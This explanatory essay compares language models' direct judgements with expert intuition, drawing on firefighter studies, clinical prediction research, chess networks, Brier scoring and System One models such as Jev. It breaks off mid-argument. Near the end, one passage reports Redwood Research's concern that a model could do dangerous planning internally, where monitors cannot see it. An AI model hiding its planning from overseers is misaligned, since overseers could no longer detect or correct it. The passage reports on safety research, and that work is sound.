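# Can language models match expert intuition, and how should progress be judged?

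## What is expert intuition, and what would it mean for a model to match it?

Expert intuition is a skilled person's fast judgement, based on recognising patterns rather than working through explicit steps. Chess masters and experienced nurses and firefighters have it, and most of them struggle to explain afterwards how they knew. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how far to trust such judgements. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have revived the argument because they also produce judgements from patterns, which they learn from enormous amounts of text. Whether a model's judgement is as good as an expert's depends a good deal on the task and on how "as good" is defined.

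In a typical case, a fire officer in the United States led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back, and turned a hose on it. The water did not have the effect he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute, the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement, directly under where they had been standing.

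The officer put his decision down to a "sixth sense". In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) explained it instead as a reaction to a mismatch he could not yet describe. Heat, noise and the effect of water usually fit a familiar pattern in a house fire, but in this one they did not.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who worked on both human psychology and early artificial intelligence, broke an intuitive judgement into three steps in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992). The situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information contains the answer. He compared the expert's memory to an encyclopedia, with the cue used to look up an entry in the index. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. People recognise a friend in the street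 without knowing which features they rely on, and they could not describe those features well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. On Simon's view, a doctor who sees a diagnosis at a glance is recognising symptoms in the same way.

Much of the early evidence on expert intuition came from chess. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves in a position, while mediocre players often did not consider the best moves at all. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight. Simon also roughly estimated how well a master can play by recognition alone. A master who plays many weaker opponents at once moves quickly and hardly calculates ahead, yet plays only a little worse than in a tournament.

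Gary Klein, the psychologist who led the firefighter study, extended the idea from single judgements to whole decisions. His team had expected commanders under time pressure to compare at least a couple of options. The commanders mostly reported that they had not compared anything, and many did not feel that they had made a decision. The team's recognition-primed decision model describes what they did instead:

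1. The commander takes in the cues at the scene, his goals and whatever he can tell about the causes at work, and matches the whole to a prototype, a kind of fire he has met many times.
2. The prototype brings with it expectations about what should happen next, and a queue of actions with the most typical one at the front.
3. He runs the first action through in his imagination. If it works there, he orders it. If it nearly works, he changes it. If it fails, he drops it and takes the next.
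4. When events contradict the expectations, as in the basement fire, he doubts the match itself and reassesses the situation.

A rescue from the same study illustrates this sequence. A woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was hanging, half conscious and face down, on the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander took less than a minute to work through the ways of securing her. He first pictured his crew turning her over to put on the standard harness, which fastens from the front, and saw that this would endanger them all. He then pictured fastening it from behind and saw that it would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same problem. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens easily from behind with one buckle.

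But the belt is made to fit sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. A plain rope would have been better, but the commander never thought of it because ropes were no longer used for rescues. Recognition quickly gives an expert a workable option, though not necessarily the best one.

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years in the job and examined 156 points in their stories at which they could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer had matched the situation to a prototype and acted on it. At fewer than 12 per cent was there any sign that the officer had compared options side by side. The evidence consists of recollections, some of them years old, and the team did not formally check whether two people would have classified the same story in the same way. In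 the study's favour, the interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate calculation and accepted other descriptions only when they found none. A more serious limit here is that the study examined how officers decide but did not measure how often they were right.

Intuition can also begin as deliberate reasoning. Kryjevskaia, Heron and Heckler (2021), in *Intuitive or rational?*, describe students who are shown two identical boxes at rest on different surfaces, each pulled with the same force. Many answer that friction is greater on the rougher surface. It is equal, because neither box moves and so friction must balance the same pull on each. A beginner has to overcome a wrong first impression to work this out, while a physicist has gone through the formal argument so often that the correct answer comes to mind first.

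### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein studied the successes of experts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training, and each time he felt that he had come to know the man and could tell how well he would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman still had the feeling of insight after seeing the figures, and he named it the illusion of validity. When he and Klein later compared their views, they expected to disagree but found that they agreed most of the time.

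They agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, whether or not anyone can name them. The person must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers interviewed them and identified the cues they were using. Several were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information could reliably predict what a share will do, the price would already reflect it, so there are few reliable patterns to learn, even in thirty years. Kahneman and Klein put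 long-range political forecasting in the same class.

Practice in a misleading environment can be worse than no practice. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

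The conditions apply to tasks more than to people. An auditor may judge accounts receivable expertly but be poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and regard it as normal in professions. Experts also cannot tell their good hunches from their bad ones by how sure they feel, since a baseless intuition feels as obvious as a sound one. The claim that a model is "better than a doctor" therefore cannot be assessed without knowing which of the doctor's judgements the model was compared with.

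### The simple rules that beat experts

Psychologists compared expert judgment with simple statistical formulas long before language models existed. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and formulas forecast outcomes ranging from success at college to violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

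Later work strengthened this finding. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formula was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis. The upper figure comes from a count, given by Kahneman and Klein, in which 63 of 136 studies favoured the formula, 65 showed no real difference, and 8 favoured the clinician. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) concluded that the mechanical method is almost always at least as good as the clinical one.

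A weighted sum can beat a trained expert in large part because people are inconsistent, and often judge the same case differently when they see it twice. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation to predict their verdicts from the 11 test scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even though each equation only applied the clinician's own habits of weighting in the same way every time.

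This does not show that experts are inept. Kahneman and Klein point out that the studies mostly concern outcomes that are hard to predict, which the formulas also often got wrong. The studies do not show clinicians missing strong, reliable cues that the formula picked up. People find such cues when they exist and feedback is good. The formulas do better when cues are weak, because they detect faint regularities and apply them the same way every time. They also do well in highly predictable settings, where people fail only through occasional lapses of attention.

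So experts are not always hard to beat. Predicting the length of psychiatric hospital stays was one of the tasks on which formulas beat clinicians by a wide margin. A language model that outdid psychiatrists at this task would have done only what simple arithmetic had already done, so it would be more informative to compare the model with the formula. To build a formula, someone has to choose the variables, measure them and collect similar cases with known outcomes. Language models are new in that they accept cases described in ordinary prose, including cases for which nobody has built a formula.

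### What happens when a model answers

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the input through the network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is added to the text before the next run. A "yes" verdict may therefore take a single forward pass, while a paragraph takes hundreds.

That mechanism lets a model answer a question in two ways. It can answer immediately from what it learned in training, which this report calls intuition-like inference. Or it can first write out a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterwards. Developers have trained some models, known as reasoning models, to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these systems generate and compare several answers within the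 chain before settling on one, and they do substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science. Users can often choose how much the model reasons, and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes settings that run from no reasoning to high. A model may also run inside a scaffold, a program that gives it web search or other tools, lets it make repeated attempts, or combines it with other models. The same model can therefore perform at several levels, and only its direct answers are candidates for intuition.

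Like human intuition, a language model's direct answer comes fast, rests on patterns from past examples, and leaves no steps to inspect. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) likens language models to what Kahneman called System 1, the quick and automatic side of human thought, and draws on Simon's idea of intuition as pattern recognition. Some engineers now design models to answer this way. In *Bongard*, a report from the company AgentBull, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) use "machine intuition" for judgements that a model makes directly from relationships it has learned. Their model receives a situation, a question and the possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating any text, typically in 36 milliseconds for a short request. One forerunner they cite is a network that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

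The analogy is weaker for feedback. A fire commander acts and then watches what the fire does. A language model gets much of its training by predicting the next piece of a text, so its predictions are corrected against the text's wording rather than against what happened to the building. Text does record many outcomes, more than any commander could see, but they mostly follow from other people's decisions, and Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires feedback on one's own judgements. Developers can supply some of this feedback. Ding and colleagues added a stage of training in which their model learned from the results of actions in simulated environments, and its accuracy on a fixed set of related test questions rose from 50.6 to 64.8 per cent. The company tested its own product, but the gain at least suggests that models lack this feedback because of how they are usually trained, not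 because of an inherent limit.

A direct answer also lacks the second half of Klein's model, in which the expert tests an option by imagining how it would play out. The commander at the overpass did this and rejected the first two options he thought of. A language model can write out this kind of check in a chain of thought but not in a one-token answer, although it may still do some checking internally.

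The evidence does not clearly support treating a model's direct answers as intuition and its written reasoning as deliberation. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark of models' intuition about how neural networks train, put the same 50 questions to models at every reasoning setting from none to maximum, and the answers rarely changed. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on policy questions, some with counter-intuitive answers, such as what happened when daycare centres began to fine parents for late pickup. Written reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in the baseline cases, but by less than 5 in the counter-intuitive ones. The paper suggests that the first written step tends to start from the intuitive guess that causes the error, and later steps only partly correct it. Physics students do something similar when they use a formula to defend the answer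 they already had.

### Three senses of "match"

People who claim or deny that a model matches expert intuition may have any of three things in mind.

A model matches an expert in **accuracy** if it is right about the world as often as the expert is. If both judge whether babies have an infection, for example, we can count how often each turns out to be right.

A model can match expert intuition through **agreement**, which means giving the same judgements as experts. Agreement is the usual measure when no outcome is available, or when the outcome will arrive too late to be useful.

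**Process.** The model reaches its judgement in the way the expert does, from the same cues and by the same route.

A model can be as accurate as an expert and still often disagree with the expert. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they err on the same 30 questions, they agree on all 100, but if they err on different ones, they agree on only 40. A model that got 80 right could agree with the doctor on at most 90, so on a test of agreement it would score lower than a less accurate model that made the same errors as the doctor. Goldberg built his equations to agree with clinicians, yet they were more accurate than the clinicians in the cases where the two disagreed.

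Kahneman and Klein trace part of the old dispute about experts to this same difference. Klein's tradition usually relies on peers to identify experts, such as the fire captain whose colleagues say the fire would not have spread so far if he had been there. Kahneman's tradition compares professionals' judgments with the best prediction that the available information allows. Experienced clinicians can pass the peer test, because they do better than novices, and still predict less accurately than a formula. A model's agreement with recognised experts is therefore worth about as much as those experts' own record on the task. It would be worth a lot with the neonatal nurses and almost nothing with stock pickers.

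Sometimes, though, researchers can only measure agreement with experts, because no later event will show whether the experts were right. Ding and colleagues, for example, cite studies of preference in which people who had to analyse their reasons ended up further from expert opinion than people who simply judged.

A match in process is the hardest to establish. Simon wrote that programs could already solve problems in a way that closely simulates human performance step by step, and he would test such a program against the path a person takes as well as the person's answer. He also warned that different people use different strategies on the same puzzle, so there may be no single expert process to match. Accuracy is poor evidence of a shared process because, as *ArchitectureIQ* notes, accuracy alone does not identify the knowledge behind a prediction. Patterns of error are more informative,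 and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* cites work in which models' reasoning errors do not always match human ones.

Someone who wants early warning of infections needs a model to be accurate, and it doesn't matter in itself if the model works very differently from an expert. The process starts to matter when conditions change. A commander whose expectations fail will notice that something is wrong, but if a model gets equally good results by a different process, its past accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will notice too. Critics who argue that models lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot put into words, are making a claim about process. They need a further argument to show that models therefore make worse judgements.

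### Scoring a probability

When answers are yes or no, accuracy is simple to count. But good judges of uncertain matters give probabilities, and a single event cannot show whether a forecast of 80 per cent was right or wrong. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the usual measure for such forecasts, now called the Brier score. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, one codes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtracts it from the forecast, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the questions. A lower score is better.

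A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. With a true chance of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 1.0 has an expected score of 0.20. Brier wanted this property because forecasters under other scoring systems had been tempted to game the score instead of predicting the weather. Forecasters cannot change the first term, *p*(1 − *p*). Even one who knows the true chances will score 0.25 on coin flips, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable.

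Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80 per cent, the event should happen about 80 per cent of the time. In one of Brier's examples, when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more, it rained only half the time.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecast useful. In another of Brier's examples, three of the ten forecast periods were wet. A forecaster with no skill who said 30 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the wet periods from the dry ones. That forecaster would score 0.21 on the scale used here. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored better, at about 0.095. (Brier's own figures are twice as large because his scale counts rain and no rain separately.)

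## How well do language models judge without reasoning step by step?

When a language model answers immediately, it has a fixed number of steps to reach the answer. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers in which each layer works on the results of the one below. A single layer can do many calculations in parallel, such as comparing every word of a question with every other word. But a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one has to fit within the number of layers, and a model with 28 layers has the same 28 however hard the question is.

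Someone tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups will usually follow the swaps one after another, so twice as many swaps take twice as long. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on a mathematical version of this task and on others, such as squaring a number repeatedly. Writing out the steps greatly improved their accuracy, especially in networks with few layers. The paper also proves that, without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. Making the network wider is a poor substitute for written steps, because, as *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves, a transformer of fixed depth stays within the same limited class of problems even if its width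 grows as a polynomial of the input's length.

These theorems describe inputs that grow without limit, so they have little bearing on questions of ordinary length. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that a similar theorem would begin to apply to three small open models only when the prompt's length in tokens was a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Yet the models showed the weakness at ordinary lengths too. Kurtulush gave them 800 school maths problems, once with 32 tokens for the answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for written reasoning. The largest model got 39.9 per cent right directly and 93.8 per cent with reasoning. Direct answers became less accurate as problems needed more steps, while the accuracy of reasoned answers stayed about the same.

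A direct answer can still draw on a lot of earlier work. People who know the times tables can multiply seven by eight without adding, because they did the adding at school. Training can do something similar for a neural network. Engineers run a slow procedure millions of times in advance and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives the procedure's answers directly. Researchers call this amortisation. It only counts as skill if the network also does well on cases outside its training data. Chess is a good test of this because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

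### Chess without search

Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, and the strongest ones do it by searching through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried to get a transformer to play well without any search. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, they had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, search for a twentieth of a second and estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of the engine about 24 years.

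They then trained a network with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The network divides the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 bands and gives each band a probability. The move's value is the average of the bands, weighted by those probabilities. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times. It then picks the move with the highest value, without explicitly examining the opponent's reply.

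The program reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Stockfish, at the setting that had produced the training data, reached 2713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the drop. Programs play on in hopeless positions where people would resign. People and programs also rarely meet on Lichess, so the two ratings may not be comparable. A chess master who looked at the games noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely. One would expect such mistakes from a player who recognises good moves but never checks them.

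Memorisation cannot explain the result, because the network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, getting every move right, and only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in its training data. The network may still search in some sense. Among small versions with equal numbers of parameters, one with 8 layers solved about twice as many puzzles as one with 4, and the gains stopped at around 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a deeper network may learn to spread a search-like calculation over its layers. They also used some real search late in games. When the network was winning easily, it tended to switch between equally good plans without finishing the game, so in those positions they had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves.

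Another team did better in the same year. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that the open-source project Leela Chess Zero built for playing strength. In one position, the network found the only move that saved a draw, which set up a fortress (a defence the attacker cannot break).

The program that Ruoss and colleagues built takes a 77-symbol code for the board plus a move and outputs only a set of chances of winning, so it is not a language model. It also had better teaching than human experts get, because a strong engine evaluated every legal move in every position. A small network trained only to copy the engine's chosen move solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles rather than 83.3, largely because each position then gave it one example to learn from instead of thirty. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model of the time that had picked up chess from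 text, solved 66.5 per cent and reached a rating of 1755 against programs. A transformer can therefore hold grandmaster-level judgement in its weights, but this one needed training that few professions could supply.

### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

A potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. How much does the camera cost? The answer is 20 cents, but 40 cents comes to mind first. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) prepared 150 new puzzles of this kind for *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, because the famous ones were probably in the models' training data. They tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from the first GPT to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT.

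| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The oldest and smallest models mostly misunderstood the puzzles. Larger ones understood them well enough to give the intuitive but wrong answer, and did so more often than people. The ChatGPT models largely avoided this mistake, but they also wrote out their reasoning for most of the puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore asked them for the shortest possible answer, with no explanation. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95 to 88 per cent, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly. The ChatGPT models thus kept most of their improvement over GPT-3 when they answered directly.

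This may take little skill. In another type of puzzle, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The answer is day 59. GPT-3's score on this type rose from 12 to 92 per cent after it saw seven solved examples, but it only had to learn to subtract one from the number in the question. This is recognition in Simon's sense, but of a very shallow pattern. Success on the study's 50 trick questions is harder to explain this way, because their false assumptions vary. One asks who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. GPT-3 caught the false assumption in 18 per cent of these questions and ChatGPT-4 in 88 per cent.

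These results are dated, and later tests have used harder material. In 2024, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave seven models classic puzzles from Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky, and found that answers to the same prompt varied widely between models. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the 2026 study of policy findings, shows a similar spread. Models had to say whether an outcome had risen, fallen or stayed the same, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. When the true finding was counter-intuitive, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 43.2 per cent.

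The models in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* also tended to repeat the same errors, so taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on these questions only from 69 to 71.9 per cent. Goldberg's equations beat clinicians by removing their inconsistency, but a model that makes the same mistake every time gains little from averaging. Models were right only 39 per cent of the time about the daycare fines, even though economists often cite that experiment. Averaged across all ways of asking, they did about as well on the counter-intuitive findings as on the obvious ones, so a surprising answer was not in itself harder to get right. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 40 cases that a single author selected and sorted.

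### Models built for direct judgement

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that only makes direct judgments. The company calls it a System One model, after Kahneman's term. A developer sends Jev some text and a question. The question can ask it to choose among options, place something on a scale, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. Jev returns probabilities without generating any text. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a community index listed more than 170 such models by October. Some are ordinary language models whose builders use the probabilities the model gives to answer letters (A, B, C and so on) as the next token.

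Bongard, the model from AgentBull, has a component made for the purpose. One part of the network reads the situation, and another reads the question and its options. A marker follows each option, and a further marker ends the question. At each marker the network holds a list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. If *h*ᵢ is the list for option *i* and *g* the list for the whole question, the judgement head gives the option the score

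*z*ᵢ = *w* · *h*ᵢ + (*A* *h*ᵢ) · (*B* *g*) / 16

where training sets *w*, *A* and *B*. The first term is a weighted sum, like the formulas that outperformed clinicians, except that the network has also worked out for itself what to measure. The second term depends on how the option fits the question as a whole. It has to be a product, because a term that depended on the question alone would add the same amount to every option and leave the probabilities unchanged. To get those probabilities, the head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total.

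Ding and colleagues trained the model in three stages. In the first, it learned from 27 million judgements, many with answers that programs had worked out exactly. The training used proper scoring rules, which, like Brier's, reward stating the true probabilities. After this stage, the wording of a question could still badly mislead the model. When questions asked for the logical opposite of the original, it got only 44.8 per cent right.

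In the second stage, the model learned to represent the same content similarly across different forms, such as a picture and its description. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from 75.7 to 85.9 per cent, though some of this gain may come from the additional training rather than the method. In the third stage, the practice in simulated environments, the team tried every legal action from a given state and trained the model on how likely each outcome was.

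The finished model got 78.05 per cent right on DecisionBench, a test of 23,900 decisions, and ranked fourth among 61 systems. Jev scored 72.0 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 69.9. The comparison is only with other models, so it cannot show whether any of them matches an expert.

AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) reports that the hiring company Jack & Jill uses Jev to narrow 6,000 candidates for a job to 2,000. In a trial covering 150 jobs, the shortlists included 94.6 per cent of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet. TypeSafe reported this figure itself. It measures only agreement with managers on a rough first screening, and nobody checked which candidates would have been good at the job.

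Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, independently tested Jev on 37 public datasets. It scored between 95 and 99 per cent on tasks such as telling whether a film review is positive and answering school science questions, but solved only 35 per cent of a set of short mystery stories. On clauses from German consumer contracts, it would rate a void clause as more likely to be void than a valid one about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Deußer and colleagues comment that this task requires legal knowledge and is not a snap decision. But an experienced contract lawyer may well spot a void clause at a glance, and expert intuition is especially valuable for judgements of that sort.

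Jev did even worse on tasks that required a series of decisions. In a text game of household tasks, it completed 35 per cent of those it had not seen before. It often repeated actions that had had no effect, whereas the officer in the basement fire took a second failure as a sign that something was wrong. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get round a hole.

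A model that judges directly also needs someone to supply the options. The commander at the overpass thought of the ladder belt himself, but such a model could have chosen it only if it was on the list. *Commit or Abstain?* cites research on medical questions in which most of the models tested struggled to recognise that the correct answer was missing from the options.

These models may have one advantage over human experts, whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its user can accept the confident answers and send the rest elsewhere. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that passing uncertain cases to a larger language model can match the larger model's accuracy at close to the smaller one's cost. Whether Jev is calibrated well enough for this depends on the task. Deußer and colleagues found its probabilities for choices well calibrated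 overall. Ding and colleagues, who built a competitor, found it badly overconfident in sorting support tickets, where its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. It also gave heads a probability of 0.80 when asked for a fair coin flip.

### When written reasoning helps and when it hurts

Written reasoning helps most when the answer depends on several steps in sequence. The three models in Kurtulush's study gained between 54 and 68 percentage points from it on two sets of maths problems, but only between 0 and 4.6 points on multiple-choice questions about school science and 57 academic and professional subjects. A survey of more than 100 papers by Sprague and colleagues, which Kurtulush cites, found the same pattern. On the 57-subject exam, 95 per cent of the benefit came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the answer. Some of the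 gains may be small because the models had little room to improve. The largest model already got 94.5 per cent of the science questions right without written reasoning, and those questions may have been in its training data.

Judging other people's or models' work falls somewhere in between. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen 3 models pick the better of two responses, with and without thinking first. For the largest model, thinking added 10.5 points on average and used less than twice the computation. Showing it seven worked examples instead added 4.5 points and used eight times the computation.

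The benefit of thinking varied widely by task. On ordinary conversations, thinking raised accuracy from 95.1 to 96.1 per cent. On pairs that were difficult to tell apart, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 78.8 per cent, and on reasoning tasks from 77.1 to 96.1. Thinking also made the model less likely to prefer a response just for being longer. On safety questions, a written checklist of what a good response should contain gave higher accuracy than thinking, at 95.3 per cent against 87.7. This is consistent with Meehl's case for explicit criteria over free deliberation. The largest model in the study had only 4 billion parameters, so gains of this size may not carry over to current leading models.

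In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, step-by-step reasoning improved results on policy questions by 26.7 points when the findings were obvious, but by only 13.8 points when they were counter-intuitive. This gives some reason to doubt that a model will correct its bad intuitions simply by reasoning for longer.

Deliberation can also make judgements worse. Ding and colleagues suggest that people who analyse their preferences may end up further from expert opinion because analysis changes which features they attend to, and the features that matter can be hard to state one by one. In Kurtulush's results, the clearest harm to a model was in programming, where the smallest model solved 74.4 per cent of the tasks directly but only 45.7 per cent after reasoning. The largest model improved from 62.2 to 85.4 per cent. This is weak evidence about intuition, because the smallest model oddly beat the largest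 on direct answers, and writing a whole function takes more than a snap judgement. On some questions, such as how neural networks will train, extra reasoning makes little difference.

### How much of a model's skill is intuition-like

Kurtulush's figures suggest that, for the largest of the three models, direct answers were roughly 43 per cent as accurate as reasoned ones on school maths, but about 97 per cent as accurate on the 57-subject exam. Guessing slightly inflates the second figure, and a current model would score differently on both tests. Still, the contrast is consistent with the rest of the evidence. When a model recognises what a text is about, recalls a fact or senses which continuation is likely, it shows most of its skill when answering directly, and that skill can fairly be called intuition-like. In mathematics and in close comparisons between two pieces of work, a large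 part of the skill appears only when the model writes out its reasoning. A reasoning model's score is therefore weak evidence of its intuition, and a score achieved with a scaffold is even weaker evidence.

Models can also learn to judge directly what they previously had to reason through. *Commit or Abstain?* describes one way to do this, which is to train a model to give in a single pass the answers it reached after reasoning. Ruoss and colleagues did much the same when they trained a model to predict the results of Stockfish's search. Physicists similarly learn to answer problems like the one about friction without working through each step.

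It is harder to say what happens inside such a pass. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing out intermediate steps. Length here means how long the task takes a human. Redwood treats this ability as unwritten reasoning, and worries that people who monitor models could not easily catch dangerous planning that never appears as text.

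Jev writes nothing, yet Deußer and colleagues found it more accurate on exam questions that involve heavy calculation than on the others, while two open models showed the opposite. Jev may calculate internally, or it may have memorised the answers to those questions. It is difficult to tell which, because the tests ruled out only the shallower kinds of memorisation and TypeSafe has not published the training data.

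## Why might models fall short of expert intuition?

Critics mostly accept that language models write fluently and pass professional exams, but argue that experts have something more. They disagree about what it is. Some point to having a body and years of practice, others to causal theories, the ability to check one's own ideas, or finer concepts. These are separate claims, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

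### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, more sharply at low speed. Most cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea against the artificial intelligence of his day. In his view, beginners follow rules, but experts have handled so many real situations, with their own bodies and alongside other people, that they simply see what each one calls for. Applied to language models, the argument goes like this:

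1. Experts acquire much of their skill by acting in the world and among other practitioners.
2. They never put much of this skill into words, so text does not contain it.
3. Language models learn mainly from text.
4. Models therefore lack much of what experts know, and judge less well wherever that knowledge matters.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that models lack the feel for how things tend to go that people get from living, and that their judgement is generally worse than people's.

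Dreyfus's argument was mainly about programs that followed rules written by programmers. Neural networks learn from examples, so that part of his argument does not apply to them. When neural networks became popular again, he replied that a network would generalise as people do only if it had human needs and a body like ours.

However, unspoken skill probably leaves some trace in text. People who cannot state the rules of their grammar still write grammatical sentences, and a model can learn the grammar from those. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) deny that models truly reason towards explanations, but they accept that human writing encodes patterns of reasoning which models pick up. The neonatal nurses who could not at first name their cues also later named them in interviews with researchers.

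Training on feedback can also teach a model skills that text does not. Dreyfus treated chess mastery as a clear example of intuition that no set of rules could capture. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on a chess engine's evaluations. It had no body and received no advice on strategy, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating against human players. But 77 symbols are enough to describe a chess position, while no record of a house fire comes close to including everything an officer might react to, such as the heat and silence in the basement fire.

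A model that misses what the officer noticed may lack his skill or only his information. To find out which, one could compare a nurse at the bedside, an equally experienced nurse who has only the written notes, and a model with the same notes. If the nurse with the notes did much better than the model, she would know something the model had not learned, as Polanyi and Dreyfus would expect. If only the nurse at the bedside did better, the model would lack information, which better sensors might supply. If the model matched the nurse at the bedside using the notes alone, that would be strong evidence against both explanations.

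### Theories that go against the data

The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, locate the difference in how people reason about causes. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A language model's answers reflect statistical patterns in past text, so the model favours what people have written most often.
2. New knowledge often starts as a belief that the existing evidence seems to contradict.
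3. People can hold such a belief because they have a theory of what causes what, and the theory tells them which experiments would produce new evidence.
4. A system that only extends past patterns cannot do this, so it cannot replace people in decisions where the future may differ from the past.

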